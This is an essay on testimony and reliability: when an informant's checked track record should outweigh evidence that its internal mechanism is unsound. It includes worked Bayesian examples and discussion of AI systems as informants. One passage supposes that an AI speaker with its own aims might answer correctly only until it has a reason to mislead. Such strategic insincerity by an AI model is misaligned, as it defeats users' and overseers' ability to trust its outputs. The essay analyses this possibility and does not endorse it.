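# Weighing an informant's track record against evidence about its internal mechanism

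## When a good record meets a doubtful mechanism

An informant is a source, such as a doctor, a newspaper, a weather service or a language model, whose statements people use to learn something they cannot check for themselves at the time. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether to believe an informant. A track record consists of the source's past answers together with independent checks of whether they were right. Mechanism evidence concerns how the source arrives at its answers, whether or not they are right. The two usually agree, since a mechanic who understands engines also tends to be good at fixing cars. But sometimes a source with an excellent record turns out to work in a way that should not produce right answers.

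Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, gives an example that needs only a small change to show the difficulty. You are in your parked car with your eyes closed, and you hear someone nearby describing the make and colour of the passing cars. Plausibly, you have some justification for believing him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold and isn't even facing the traffic. Goldman says this certainly defeats your justification, which seems right.

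We can add a detail to Goldman's story. Your dashboard camera has been filming the road, and you have compared the film with the man's last hundred descriptions. All hundred were right. He is still blindfolded, and he now announces a green Volvo. Should you believe him?

If a blindfolded man correctly names the makes and colours of a hundred passing cars, he isn't guessing. He may have an earpiece and a friend at an upstairs window, or a thin blindfold and a mirror. Or a film crew might be sending the same cars round the block in a fixed order that he has memorised. Each explanation fits his record, but they have different implications for his future accuracy. He could still identify an unexpected delivery van if his friend were describing the traffic, but not if he were relying on a memorised list.

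An informant has given many answers in certain conditions, and independent checks have found them right. Evidence then arrives about how the informant produces its answers, and that evidence alone would lead one to expect many of them to be wrong. How much should the listener rely on the next answer, and how does that depend on whether the conditions are still those in which the informant built up its record? The listener wants to know the informant's reliability, meaning the share of right answers it would give over a stated range of questions and conditions. The hundred checks and the blindfold are both evidence about that share. The listener is also worse off than someone who has no idea how the informant works, because the listener knows something about the process and it looks bad. Mere ignorance of the process need not trouble reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable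 process produced it, whether or not the believer understands that process.

### Who has to earn trust

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any assertion made to an audience, not just statements in court. Much of what people believe rests on it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. Yet a speaker's word alone looks like a weak basis for belief, because the speaker may be lying or mistaken, and hearers can seldom check for either during a conversation.

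One response is reductionism, which goes back at least to David Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Reductionists are mainly worried about gullibility, because without this requirement a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger on an arbitrary website as long as the reader had no specific reason to doubt him.

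Reductionists disagree about what the reasons for trusting testimony have to support. The ambitious version requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is hard to get. If you check Alice by asking Bill, and Bill by asking Carly, you either end up back at Alice or have to keep asking new people forever. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history and medicine in person either. A single reliability figure for all testimony would also not be very useful, since your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics.

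Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that this general project is hopeless but argues that nobody needs it. Her local reductionism requires only grounds to trust this speaker about this matter on this occasion, and a track record is one ordinary source of such grounds. Each time a hearer independently confirms something a speaker has said, she gains a little inductive support for trusting the speaker more widely. Critics reply that even this requirement is too demanding. A three-year-old has not had time to confirm her parents' reports, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet both seem entitled to believe what they hear. Some critics also cite findings in social psychology suggesting that people are poor at detecting false statements, so that a duty to watch for signs of falsehood would leave very few beliefs based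 on testimony justified.

Anti-reductionists make trust the default. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so testimony deserves the same initial credit as perception. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, the best-known modern statement of the view, a person is entitled to accept as true anything that is presented as true and that he understands, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge insists that this is not a generalisation from experience, so the entitlement does not depend on evidence that speakers are usually right. Coady reaches a similar view from the failure of the ambitious kind of reductionism. He argues that if nobody has enough first-hand evidence to establish that testimony is reliable, and people still learn from it, the right to trust it must come from elsewhere.

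Goldman is not fully convinced that anti-reductionism is needed. Small children mostly hear people talk about things like the cat or the toy under the piano, and they can see that the speaker sees these things too. So even a child may gather decent evidence that people talk about what they know. Jennifer Lackey also describes a case that is awkward for anti-reductionists. Aliens drop a notebook containing what appears to be an English account of hungry tigers eating some of their friends. It would be strange to believe the account, even though you have no reason not to.

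We don't need to settle this dispute to judge the case of the blindfolded man. Both sides hold that a hearer's belief is justified only if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, that is, no standing reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses almost the same wording for this condition on each side. Goldman points out that if a stranger in the street asserts a difficult theorem, it matters a great deal on either theory whether he turns out to be a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. The blindfold likewise destroys your justification, whether it came from experience of speakers or from a principle like Burge's.

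The hundred checks bear on the word "undefeated." A reductionist will say that the record earned the man your trust and that the blindfold has now put that trust in doubt. An anti-reductionist will say that he already had your trust and the record only strengthened it. Both must then decide whether the blindfold still counts against him after a hundred right answers, and neither theory settles that.

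A hearer also needs a standard for how strong the evidence against a speaker must be to suspend trust. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only raise the question. On a strict standard, raising the question is enough to suspend trust until the hearer has looked into it, while on a lax one, trust survives anything short of strong evidence. A blindfold would normally meet either standard, but a rumour that the man has poor eyesight would meet only the strict one.

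### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock calls a reason prima facie if it supports a conclusion but can lose its force when more information comes in. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

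His example is an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to think it is red. Then you learn that a red light is shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. You should no longer infer that the object is red. But you have no reason to think it is some other colour either, because red things look red under red light too. You have lost your reason for assuming that the object would not look red unless it were red.

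The blindfold works like the red light. It undermines the assumption that the man would not say "green Volvo" unless one were going by, but it gives you no reason to think that the passing car is not a green Volvo. If a second bystander with a clear view called out "blue Ford", that would be a rebutting defeater, and you would be weighing one report against another.

The record bears on that assumption. A hundred checked descriptions, all correct, are strong evidence that what the man says depends on what is on the road. So although the blindfold only undercuts the belief about the Volvo, it conflicts directly with the record about whether his descriptions depend on the traffic. Undercutting evidence therefore doesn't always cancel trust. It does if it withstands the opposing evidence, which here is substantial.

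Pollock's theory partly accommodates this. A defeater that is itself defeated loses its power, and the original belief is restored. If you learn that someone switched the red light off before you looked, you may go back to believing that the object is red. When opposing reasons are equally good, he says to withhold belief. If Smith tells you it is raining, Jones tells you it is a fine sunny day, and you think them equally reliable, you should believe neither. But his 1994 account sorts steps of reasoning into undefeated, provisionally defeated and defeated outright, with nothing in between. You can use it to work out what follows once you have decided whether the record defeats the doubt raised by the blindfold, but not to work out how many right answers that would take.

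Pollock describes an informant, Robert, who becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants and who says that the elephant beside him looks pink. Believing him would give you a reason to doubt him. Pollock concludes that it would not be reasonable to accept even that the elephant looks pink. A thermometer that goes wrong above fifty degrees and now reads sixty raises the same problem. Years of accurate readings at room temperature give you no reason to trust the current reading.

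### Competence and sincerity

The blindfold suggests that the man cannot know what he is talking about. If you had instead opened your eyes to find him facing the road, with good eyesight, taking bets from passers-by on the colour of the next car, you would wonder whether he was saying what he believed. Fricker bases her definition of trustworthiness on this difference. A speaker is trustworthy in making a particular statement if she is sincere, meaning that she believes it, and competent about the matter, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert it on that occasion, it would be true.

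Hearers judge a speaker's sincerity and competence in different ways. Fricker thinks insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, because few people are expert at hiding it (the psychological findings her critics cite suggest this is optimistic). Honest mistakes don't show in this way, so to judge competence a hearer usually needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and situation. On everyday matters, such as what someone had for breakfast, Fricker allows the hearer to assume competence while staying alert for signs against it, but she doesn't allow this on harder subjects. Goldman gives the example of a juror who didn't see the crime but can still learn whether an eyewitness was at the scene and how he did on an eyesight test. Both are mechanism evidence, and the juror can gather them without having any opinion about who committed the crime.

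A track record does not separate competence from sincerity. A hundred correct descriptions show that, barring flukes, the man knew what was passing and reported it truthfully each time, but they do not show whether his competence or his sincerity would fail first. He is likely to become less competent when conditions change, such as when fog comes down or the friend at the window leaves for lunch. If he acquires a reason to mislead, he is likely to become insincere, and that can happen even when the street looks exactly the same.

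Fricker holds that a theory of the speaker, covering what she believes, what she wants and what she is in a position to know, predicts her trustworthiness better than extrapolating from her past accuracy. When the two conflict, Fricker thinks the theory should override a correlation that nobody can explain. She gives the example of Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects the person who has fed it every day to keep feeding it, until the day that person wrings its neck. Fricker remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had interpreted its feeder.

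The advice is good for the chicken, but applying it to the blindfolded man requires further argument. A farmer fattening a chicken for the table has a reason to feed it every day, so the theory about the farmer explains the whole record and also predicts that it will end. The theory that the man cannot know what is on the road predicted mistakes, but all hundred of his answers were right. A theory that doesn't fit the existing evidence is a much weaker reason to override that evidence, and we should suspect that it leaves something out, such as the earpiece. How far mechanism evidence should outweigh a record therefore depends a good deal on whether it can also explain the record.

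### Speakers and instruments

Sincerity makes sense only for something that can mean what it says. Edward Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information, and ties the concept of knowledge to informants alone. A person who tells you the temperature is an informant, while a thermometer is a source. For Craig, someone who lacks the relevant belief is at most a potential source, even if you could learn the truth by observing her. His use of "informant" is narrower than the plain one, which covers anything whose statements people use to learn what they cannot check. Fricker similarly excludes from testimony what she calls the "barometer" approach, in which a listener discovers that certain sounds correlate with certain states of the world and relies on that, without treating whoever makes the sounds as an agent.

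Whether AI systems count as informants in Craig's sense is disputed. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people already treat them as informants in ordinary use. Users argue with a chatbot, accept "I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed when it is evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. Petruzella's broader argument is that it is inconsistent to treat a system as an informant about facts and then dismiss whatever it says about its own inner states. Petruzella acknowledges that the evidence is partly introspective. Because it concerns how people behave, it also leaves open whether the systems merit this treatment. Petruzella also grants that researchers and developers can treat outputs as data to verify without being inconsistent.

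There are reasons to side with those users. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony describes testimony as the product of an intention to communicate, and whether a language model has intentions is contested. If it has no beliefs either, it is only a source, not an informant, by Craig's test. Whatever the model is, a user who relies on it only because its answers have so far matched the facts is taking Fricker's barometer approach.

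The weighing problem arises whether an AI system is an instrument or a speaker. Suppose a thermometer has agreed with a laboratory instrument a hundred times, and you then find that its sensor is not connected to the display. Like the listener in the car, you would want to know where the right readings came from and whether they will continue when the weather changes. The classification matters for sincerity. If an AI system is only an instrument, only its competence can fail. If it is a speaker, or enough like one to have aims that its statements serve, it might also have given a long run of right answers because it has not yet had a reason to give a wrong one.

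## What a track record shows

The listener in the parked car could check the blindfolded man's descriptions against a film, but most people who rely on an expert have nothing like that. To score a doctor's or an astronomer's past answers, you need to know the right ones, and a layperson who knew those would hardly need the expert. So it isn't obvious how a layperson could learn an expert's track record.

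Goldman answers that a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, an untrained person can't say in advance what will fix a broken air-conditioning system, but she can tell afterwards whether the room is getting cooler. If someone is repeatedly right about claims like these, Goldman thinks novices can infer that she has "some special manner of knowing", even if they don't know what it is.

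The obvious rival explanation is luck, and its plausibility depends on the questions. Somebody who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. A doctor who picked at random from tens of thousands of medicines, to use Goldman's example, would do worse than that on a single patient. (This is a little generous to doctors, since several medicines may work and many patients recover without any. The comparison should be with people who had no treatment.)

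Goldman admits that novices often can't check an expert's track record. A juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each of two rival expert witnesses has been right. But the few experts whom novices have checked can train others and vouch for them, so those checks also give novices evidence about experts they haven't checked.

### From past answers to the next one

Goldman's novice first concludes from the expert's past successes that the expert has some way of knowing. She then expects more right answers because she expects that way of knowing to last. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gives an example that isolates the first step.

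Maher asked people about two cases in which someone tosses a normal-looking coin 99 times. In the first, a subject notes the results as they happen. When asked for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, the subject reads back the 99 and adds that the hundredth will be heads. In the second, the subject writes down 100 outcomes before the tossing starts, ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match the list. In both cases, the subject has made a statement about 100 tosses and the first 99 agree with it. But people gave heads on the hundredth toss a probability of about a half in the first case and close to one in the second.

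Maher shows that probability theory supports this reaction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the subject's method is either perfectly reliable or pure guesswork. The probability that the hundredth call is right is then the probability that the method is reliable, plus half the probability that it is guesswork. Reading back known results doesn't change either probability, because any guesser can do it. Each correct call made in advance doubles the odds that the method is reliable, because a reliable method is always right and a guesser is right half the time. If you start with one chance in a million that the subject can predict coin tosses, the odds are roughly even after twenty correct calls and about a thousand to one after thirty, and by 99 the probability of guesswork is negligible.

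Maher thinks chemists judged Dmitri Mendeleyev's method by its track record. In 1871 Mendeleyev used the gaps in his table of 62 elements to describe three undiscovered elements. Looking for patterns among the elements had a poor reputation at the time. When the chemist Newlands presented a similar scheme in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. After other chemists discovered gallium and scandium, which both fitted Mendeleyev's descriptions, the Royal Society gave him a medal, four years before anyone found the third element. Adding two elements to the 62 already known can't explain such a change of mind. Maher thinks chemists changed their minds because the two predictions had shown that the method was good.

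The result assumes that you weren't already certain the subject was guessing. If you were, even 99 correct calls would leave your probability that the next call is correct at one half. A blindfold makes guessing look much more likely, but it shouldn't make anyone certain of it. The result also depends on Maher's definition of a reliable method as one that gets the hundredth toss right too. A conjuror who had rigged only the first 99 tosses would have the same record, but it wouldn't help you predict the hundredth.

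### What the numbers come to

Most informants are sometimes wrong but aren't merely guessing. The oldest formula for estimating how often an informant is right is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p is equally likely at the start (Zabell, 1989). After r successes in m trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (r + 1)/(m + 2).

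A source whose chance of being right is p has a perfect record over m answers with probability p^m, so we average p over all its possible values, weighting each by p^m. This average is the integral of p^(m+1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(m + 2), divided by the integral of p^m over the same range, which is 1/(m + 1). The result is (m + 1)/(m + 2). For the blindfolded man's hundred correct descriptions, that is 101/102, or about 99%.

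Under the same assumptions, the probability that his next hundred descriptions will all be right is only 101/201, or about a half. Laplace's starting point gives no weight to the hypothesis that a source is always right, however long its record. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss an alternative that the biologist Haldane proposed in 1932, which gives that hypothesis a positive probability. Suppose you put half of your initial probability on "always right" and spread the other half evenly, as Laplace did. After a hundred right answers, the probability of another perfect hundred is about 99.5%.

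So two listeners can agree about the record and still put the chance of another perfect hundred at 50% and 99.5%, only because they started from different assumptions, which statisticians call priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have never happened, warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice, and recommends putting what you actually know into the prior. Laplace's rule isn't neutral in every case. Before any answers have come in, it gives a source an even chance of being right, which is too low for a qualified surgeon and far too high for a stranger guessing the make and colour of a car.

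A second formula, the rule of three, uses no priors and gives an upper limit on the error rate. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report a series of operations with no complications. The limit is about 1% after 300 trials without an error, and about 3% after the blindfolded man's hundred.

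If a source made mistakes 1% of the time, its chance of answering all 300 questions correctly would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. At a higher error rate, the chance would be even lower. The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, because 5% is one in twenty. A clean record can establish little about rare disasters, since putting the error rate below one in ten thousand with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 faultless trials.

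Both formulas assume that the next question is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones. If the man made all his descriptions in sunshine, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that his next description will be correct on another sunny day, but that figure doesn't carry over to fog. Both formulas also assume that mistakes occur independently. A hundred descriptions from one sunny afternoon may count as a hundred trials of his ability to tell a Ford from a Volvo, but because the weather was the same throughout, they are closer to a single trial of how he copes with it.

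### How a perfect record can mislead

Suppose you write to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week you write only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and split them in the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct forecasts. She may well pay for the eleventh, although you know nothing about share prices.

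Her ten letters are stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the record reached the person judging it. If you print her story in an advertisement, readers learn nothing from it, because the scheme was certain to produce one such person. She has slightly better evidence. Her chance of being the lucky one was 1 in 1,024, so for her the letters multiply the odds that you are a real forecaster by 1,024, just as ten correct coin calls would. If those odds started at one in a million, they are now about one in a thousand, which is still too low to justify sending you money. Selection can mislead in the same way when nobody intends to deceive, for instance when a newspaper looks through thousands of fund managers and profiles the one who has beaten the market ten years running.

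A forecaster can also raise his success rate by making several predictions about the same event and counting each one separately. *Beyond chance* (Wapner, 2025) describes a forecaster who always predicts heads on a fair coin. He starts with one prediction and doubles the number of predictions for the next toss after each miss, until heads comes up. If the tosses are tails, tails, heads, he gets four predictions out of seven right. His success rate averages about 80% over completed runs, and he can publish it without falsifying anything, though each prediction still has an even chance of being right. Pooling all the predictions from many runs would slowly bring the figure back towards one half. A listener should therefore check how many separate questions a record contains.

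A track record also needs a check that doesn't depend on the source. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) discusses Roxanne, a character from a paper by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne can tell how much fuel is in her car only by looking at the gauge. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she does the same. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because a broken gauge would also have scored ten out of ten.

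Philosophers agree that Roxanne makes a mistake but disagree about where. If we may trust an unverified source by default, as Burge thinks we may with testimony, then she seems entitled to believe on the first day that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", and together these imply that the reading is correct. Ten correct readings are then ordinary inductive evidence that the gauge is reliable. Anyone who accepts the first step but rejects the conclusion has to find a faulty step in between, and Barnett argues that this is hard to do. He defends a qualified version of the simpler diagnosis, that Roxanne wasn't entitled to believe the gauge about the fuel in the first place. On either diagnosis, a check counts toward a track record only if it could have shown the source to be wrong.

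Few people check a source as badly as Roxanne, but partial versions of her mistake are common. An editor who confirms a newspaper's story in a second paper may not know that both copied it from the same agency. Goldman similarly argues that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have echoed the first whether or not the first was right.

### Which past cases count

Even an honest, independently checked track record is a record on a particular kind of question. Suppose a sports reporter has picked the winner in each of the last ten horse races he covered, and he now tells you who will win a yacht race. He has ten successes out of ten if you treat this as a question about sport, but no record if you treat it as one about sailing. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants in an experiment a story much like this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between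 Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

Every new question belongs to many groups of past questions, and the source may have done well in some of them and badly in others. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Picking the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because although those cases are more like the new one, there are few of them to estimate an error rate from. Suppose a medical advice service has given 300 faultless answers, 12 of them about children. We can be 95% confident that its error rate for patients in general is below about 1%. For a question about a child, using only the 12 answers about children, the same method gives an upper limit of about 22%.

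Reliabilism has the same kind of difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose you look out of a dirty window at dusk and conclude that there is a heron by the pond. Reliabilists will ask whether the process behind this belief was reliable. But that process can be described as eyesight, eyesight at dusk, or eyesight at dusk through a dirty window, and these produce true beliefs at different rates. A reliabilist has to pick one description before judging whether the process was reliable.

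A listener can often narrow down what a track record covers by asking what the source depends on. Dusk matters a great deal if an informant recognises herons by their shape rather than their call. So some knowledge of the mechanism can help to interpret the record before any conflict between the two arises.

### Questions seen in advance

A record can look like a series of predictions when the source already had the answers, like Maher's subject reading back the 99 tosses. This is a practical problem for AI models, because their training data contain a great deal of text and code from the internet, which may include the questions that people later use to test them.

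SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects that AI companies used for some time to compare their models. A model has to fix a fault in the software, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI released an audit of the set on 23 February 2026 and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the news site The Decoder, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

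Remembering a problem raises a model's score above its ability, and a test that rejects correct repairs lowers it. You can't assume that these effects cancel out, and they may even interact. If a test accepts only the original programmers' repair, a model that has seen that repair has a large advantage over one that works out a different correct repair. A high score would then partly measure memory, which won't help a user with a new bug in her own software.

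### When a source says something implausible

Listeners often start judging a source's reliability before they can check its claims, by noticing whether what it says sounds right. Bayesian models, which revise beliefs according to the rules of probability, imply that this is reasonable up to a point. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Collins and colleagues describe, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers as if by flipping a coin. Suppose you think these are equally likely, and the source asserts a claim you had thought 10% likely. A reliable source would assert it only if it were true, so with probability 10%, while an unreliable one would assert it half the time. The probability that the source is reliable therefore drops from 50% to about 17%, though the probability that the claim is true still rises from 10% to 25%.

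A second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also allows for sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth. If such a source asserts something, that is a reason to disbelieve the claim.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason in these ways. Participants read, for example, that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Other participants were told that Michael was a drug addict. In one experiment, 131 people rated the source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading the claim. On average, expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. When the experiment was repeated with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, expected claims raised the rating by a similar amount, 0.51. But unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, which was too small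 and uncertain to show whether there was an effect.

Another experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that Michael had said something expected or unexpected to someone else, then rated how convincing they found a new claim from him on a different subject. Their ratings averaged 0.64 points higher if his earlier remark had been expected. Comparisons with a group who had read no earlier remark were inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether the expected remark helped him or the unexpected one hurt him. Other participants rated claims before and after learning who had made them, and became less convinced when the source was someone like the drug addict. This result fits Olsson and Angere's model better than the coin-flipping model.

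Nobody had told the participants that the surprising claims were false. They were judging the source by their own expectations, and Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject that she can safely use this way. For example, an eclipse forecast for 2130 may sound absurd to someone who knows no astronomy. Collins and colleagues also point out that judging sources this way can drive groups apart, because each group hears surprising claims from the other and trusts it less.

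A good record partly protects a source's credibility when it makes an unlikely claim. In the coin-flipping model, if you are 99% sure that a source is reliable and it makes a claim you thought had a 10% chance of being true, your confidence in the source falls only to about 95%. If you thought the claim had a 1% chance, your confidence falls to about 66%, which is a large loss for a single remark that may well be true. The chemists who doubted Mendeleyev's predictions in 1871 had reasonable grounds, and they changed their minds when the elements were discovered.

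## How evidence about the mechanism changes what the record shows

The blindfold suggests that the man beside your car can't tell which cars are passing and so must be guessing. Someone who knows which cars are common might guess both make and colour correctly one time in twenty, and would get a hundred in a row right about once in 10^130 attempts. So the man isn't guessing, however thick the blindfold looks.

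You could have reached this conclusion long before the hundredth car. Suppose that when you open your eyes you think the odds are 999 to 1 that he has no access to the traffic. A man with access would nearly always be right, so each correct description multiplies the odds that he has access by about twenty. Those odds are about 8 to 1 after three correct descriptions and about 3,200 to 1 after five. Goldman was right that the blindfold destroys your justification if you have no record, but with these numbers three correct descriptions are enough to restore it.

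You still don't know how he does it. A mirror, a friend talking into his earpiece or a memorised list would each have made him right a hundred times, so his record doesn't favour one over another. If you thought the earpiece twice as likely as the mirror before you counted his successes, you should still think so afterwards.

Each explanation predicts that he will start making mistakes under different conditions. If he relies on the mirror, he will make them after dark. If he relies on the friend at the window, he may still be right then, because the friend may see well enough by the street lights. If he relies on the memorised list, the hour won't matter, but he will be wrong when something unexpected, such as a delivery van, turns into the street.

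So you should believe him about the green Volvo, as long as nothing his method depends on has changed since the last car. His record removes the doubt that the blindfold raises about cars like the hundred he has already described, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the van. If you hadn't known about the blindfold, you would have assumed he was watching the road and trusted him about the van as well.

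### A worked example

An art dealer buys old paintings on the advice of a valuer, Nora, who tells him whether each one is genuine. She has judged many hundreds of paintings in their original frames. Laboratory tests later showed that she was right about 99% of them.

Nora may be sound, meaning that she judges by the paint. Or she may judge by the frame, which is a proxy, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in familiar conditions but isn't what makes it right. Few forgers in this trade bother to find a frame of the right period, so a valuer who looked only at frames would also be right 99% of the time.

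Familiar conditions are like those in which Nora made her record, which here means paintings in their original frames. Unfamiliar conditions differ in a way that could matter, as when a previous owner has reframed the painting. A sound valuer is right on 97% of reframed paintings, slightly less than usual because the original frames helped her a little too. A valuer who relies on frames is right on 50% of them, which is no better than chance.

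The dealer knows the trade, and he thinks that nine in ten valuers with a record like Nora's are sound. He therefore expects her to be right about a painting in its original frame with probability 0.99. For a reframed painting, he averages over the two possibilities:

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.92

He then looks for evidence about her method. He records her eye movements while she works and measures how long she spends on the frame. Suppose this test flags 80% of the valuers who rely on frames. It also flags 10% of sound valuers, some of whom simply like frames. That 10% is the test's false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports a fault in a source that has none. (To find these rates, the dealer would need to test valuers whose methods he already knew, and if the rates were wrong, so would be everything he calculated from them.)

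The test flags Nora. Out of 1,000 valuers with her record, 100 rely on frames, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 are sound, and the test flags 90 of them. So 80 of the 170 flagged valuers rely on frames, and the probability that Nora is one of them is about 0.47. She is still slightly more likely to be sound than not, even though she failed a fairly good test.

The dealer's forecast for paintings in their original frames stays at 0.99, because both kinds of valuer are equally good at those. For reframed paintings, it falls:

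0.53 × 0.97 + 0.47 × 0.50 = 0.75

The flag has raised the risk of a mistake about a reframed painting from about 8% to 25%, but hasn't changed the risk for other paintings.

The dealer can now find twenty reframed paintings, ask Nora about them, and send them all to the laboratory. Suppose she is right about all twenty. A sound valuer would do that 54% of the time, and a valuer who relied on frames would do it about once in a million times. The probability that Nora relies on frames becomes negligible, and the probability that she is right about the next reframed painting rises to 0.97. Even if she had made one mistake in the twenty, the odds would be nearly 20,000 to 1 that she was sound.

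| What the dealer knows | Probability that Nora relies on frames | Next answer right, original frame | Next answer right, reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her record only | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Her record, and the test flags her | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Her record, the flag, and 20 out of 20 on reframed paintings | about 0.000002 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Her record, and the test does not flag her | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

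The 0.97 in the third row depends on the twenty checks and on the dealer's assumptions that there are just two kinds of valuer and that he knows how good each is. Laplace's rule gives 95% for twenty successes in twenty trials, and with no assumptions about Nora's method, he could be 95% confident only that her error rate on reframed paintings was below about 14%. If Nora might instead be judging by the signature, twenty reframed paintings with genuine-looking signatures won't reveal it, and he would need to include some good forgeries of signatures.

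### When the record makes the mechanism irrelevant

Suppose the dealer checks another thousand of Nora's judgements on paintings in their original frames, instead of buying twenty laboratory tests on reframed ones. She is right about 990 of the thousand. He has learned nothing about whether she relies on frames, because he would have expected the same result either way. The probability is still 0.47, so the forecast for reframed paintings is still 0.75.

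This depends on the two kinds of valuer being equally accurate in familiar conditions, which would be a coincidence in real life. But a small difference in accuracy changes little. If valuers who relied on frames were right 98% of the time about paintings in their original frames, and sound valuers 99% of the time, it would take about 670 further checks on such paintings to cancel the flag against a sound valuer, compared with about three right answers on reframed paintings.

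In probability theory, one fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change your forecast. For the next painting in its original frame, Nora's record screens off the evidence about her method. The dealer knows that she is right about 99% of these, and learning why wouldn't change his forecast. For a reframed painting, her record doesn't screen off that evidence, because the two methods that fit the record give different forecasts.

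Even in familiar conditions, a short record does little to make evidence about the mechanism redundant. After one correct description, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 that the blindfolded man was guessing, so your forecast for the next car would depend almost entirely on the blindfold.

The listener also has to know that the next case is a familiar one, and when that is uncertain, evidence about the mechanism often matters again. Suppose the dealer starts buying from a new supplier. All the paintings arrive in period frames, but he suspects that somebody has swapped the frame on one in ten without leaving a trace. The flag then doubles the chance that Nora is wrong about one of these paintings, from 1.7% to 3.4%, even though they look exactly like those in her record.

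He thought of asking about swapped frames only because he suspected that Nora was looking at them. He couldn't have learned from her record alone that the frame matters more than the size or the subject. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on an online forum, makes a similar point when it compares "black box" judgements of experts, based on their past accuracy, with "clear box" ones, based on what makes them accurate. It lists several advantages of looking inside, including a better estimate of how far someone's expertise generalises. A commenter replies that people can seldom look inside an expert directly, so they rely on outward signs like a prestigious university or a nice suit, which are also proxies.

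So the question "How far should I trust Nora?" has no single answer. After the flag, the dealer should be 99% confident in what she says about one kind of painting and 75% confident about another. An average of the two would be wrong for both kinds, and it would depend on how many of each he happened to buy. The same is true of any informant. People talk about trusting a doctor or a newspaper as a whole, which is harmless as long as the questions stay much the same.

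### What is at stake

Whether to act on an answer also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the dealer makes £1,000 when he buys a genuine painting and loses £9,000 when he buys a forgery, and that he can decline to buy at no cost. If Nora says that a painting is genuine and her answer is right with probability p, he gains on average if

p × £1,000 > (1 − p) × £9,000

which means that p must be above 0.9. In general, if a mistake costs c times as much as a right answer gains, it is worth relying on the source only when its chance of being right is above c/(c + 1).

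With these stakes, the dealer should act on Nora's word about paintings in their original frames both before and after the flag, and can expect to make about £900 on each. For reframed paintings, the forecast was 0.92 before the flag, and he would have made about £230 on each on average. After the flag it is 0.75, and he would lose about £1,500 on each on average, so he should stop acting on her word about them. Three correct answers on reframed paintings would bring the forecast back to just under 0.92, and he could start again.

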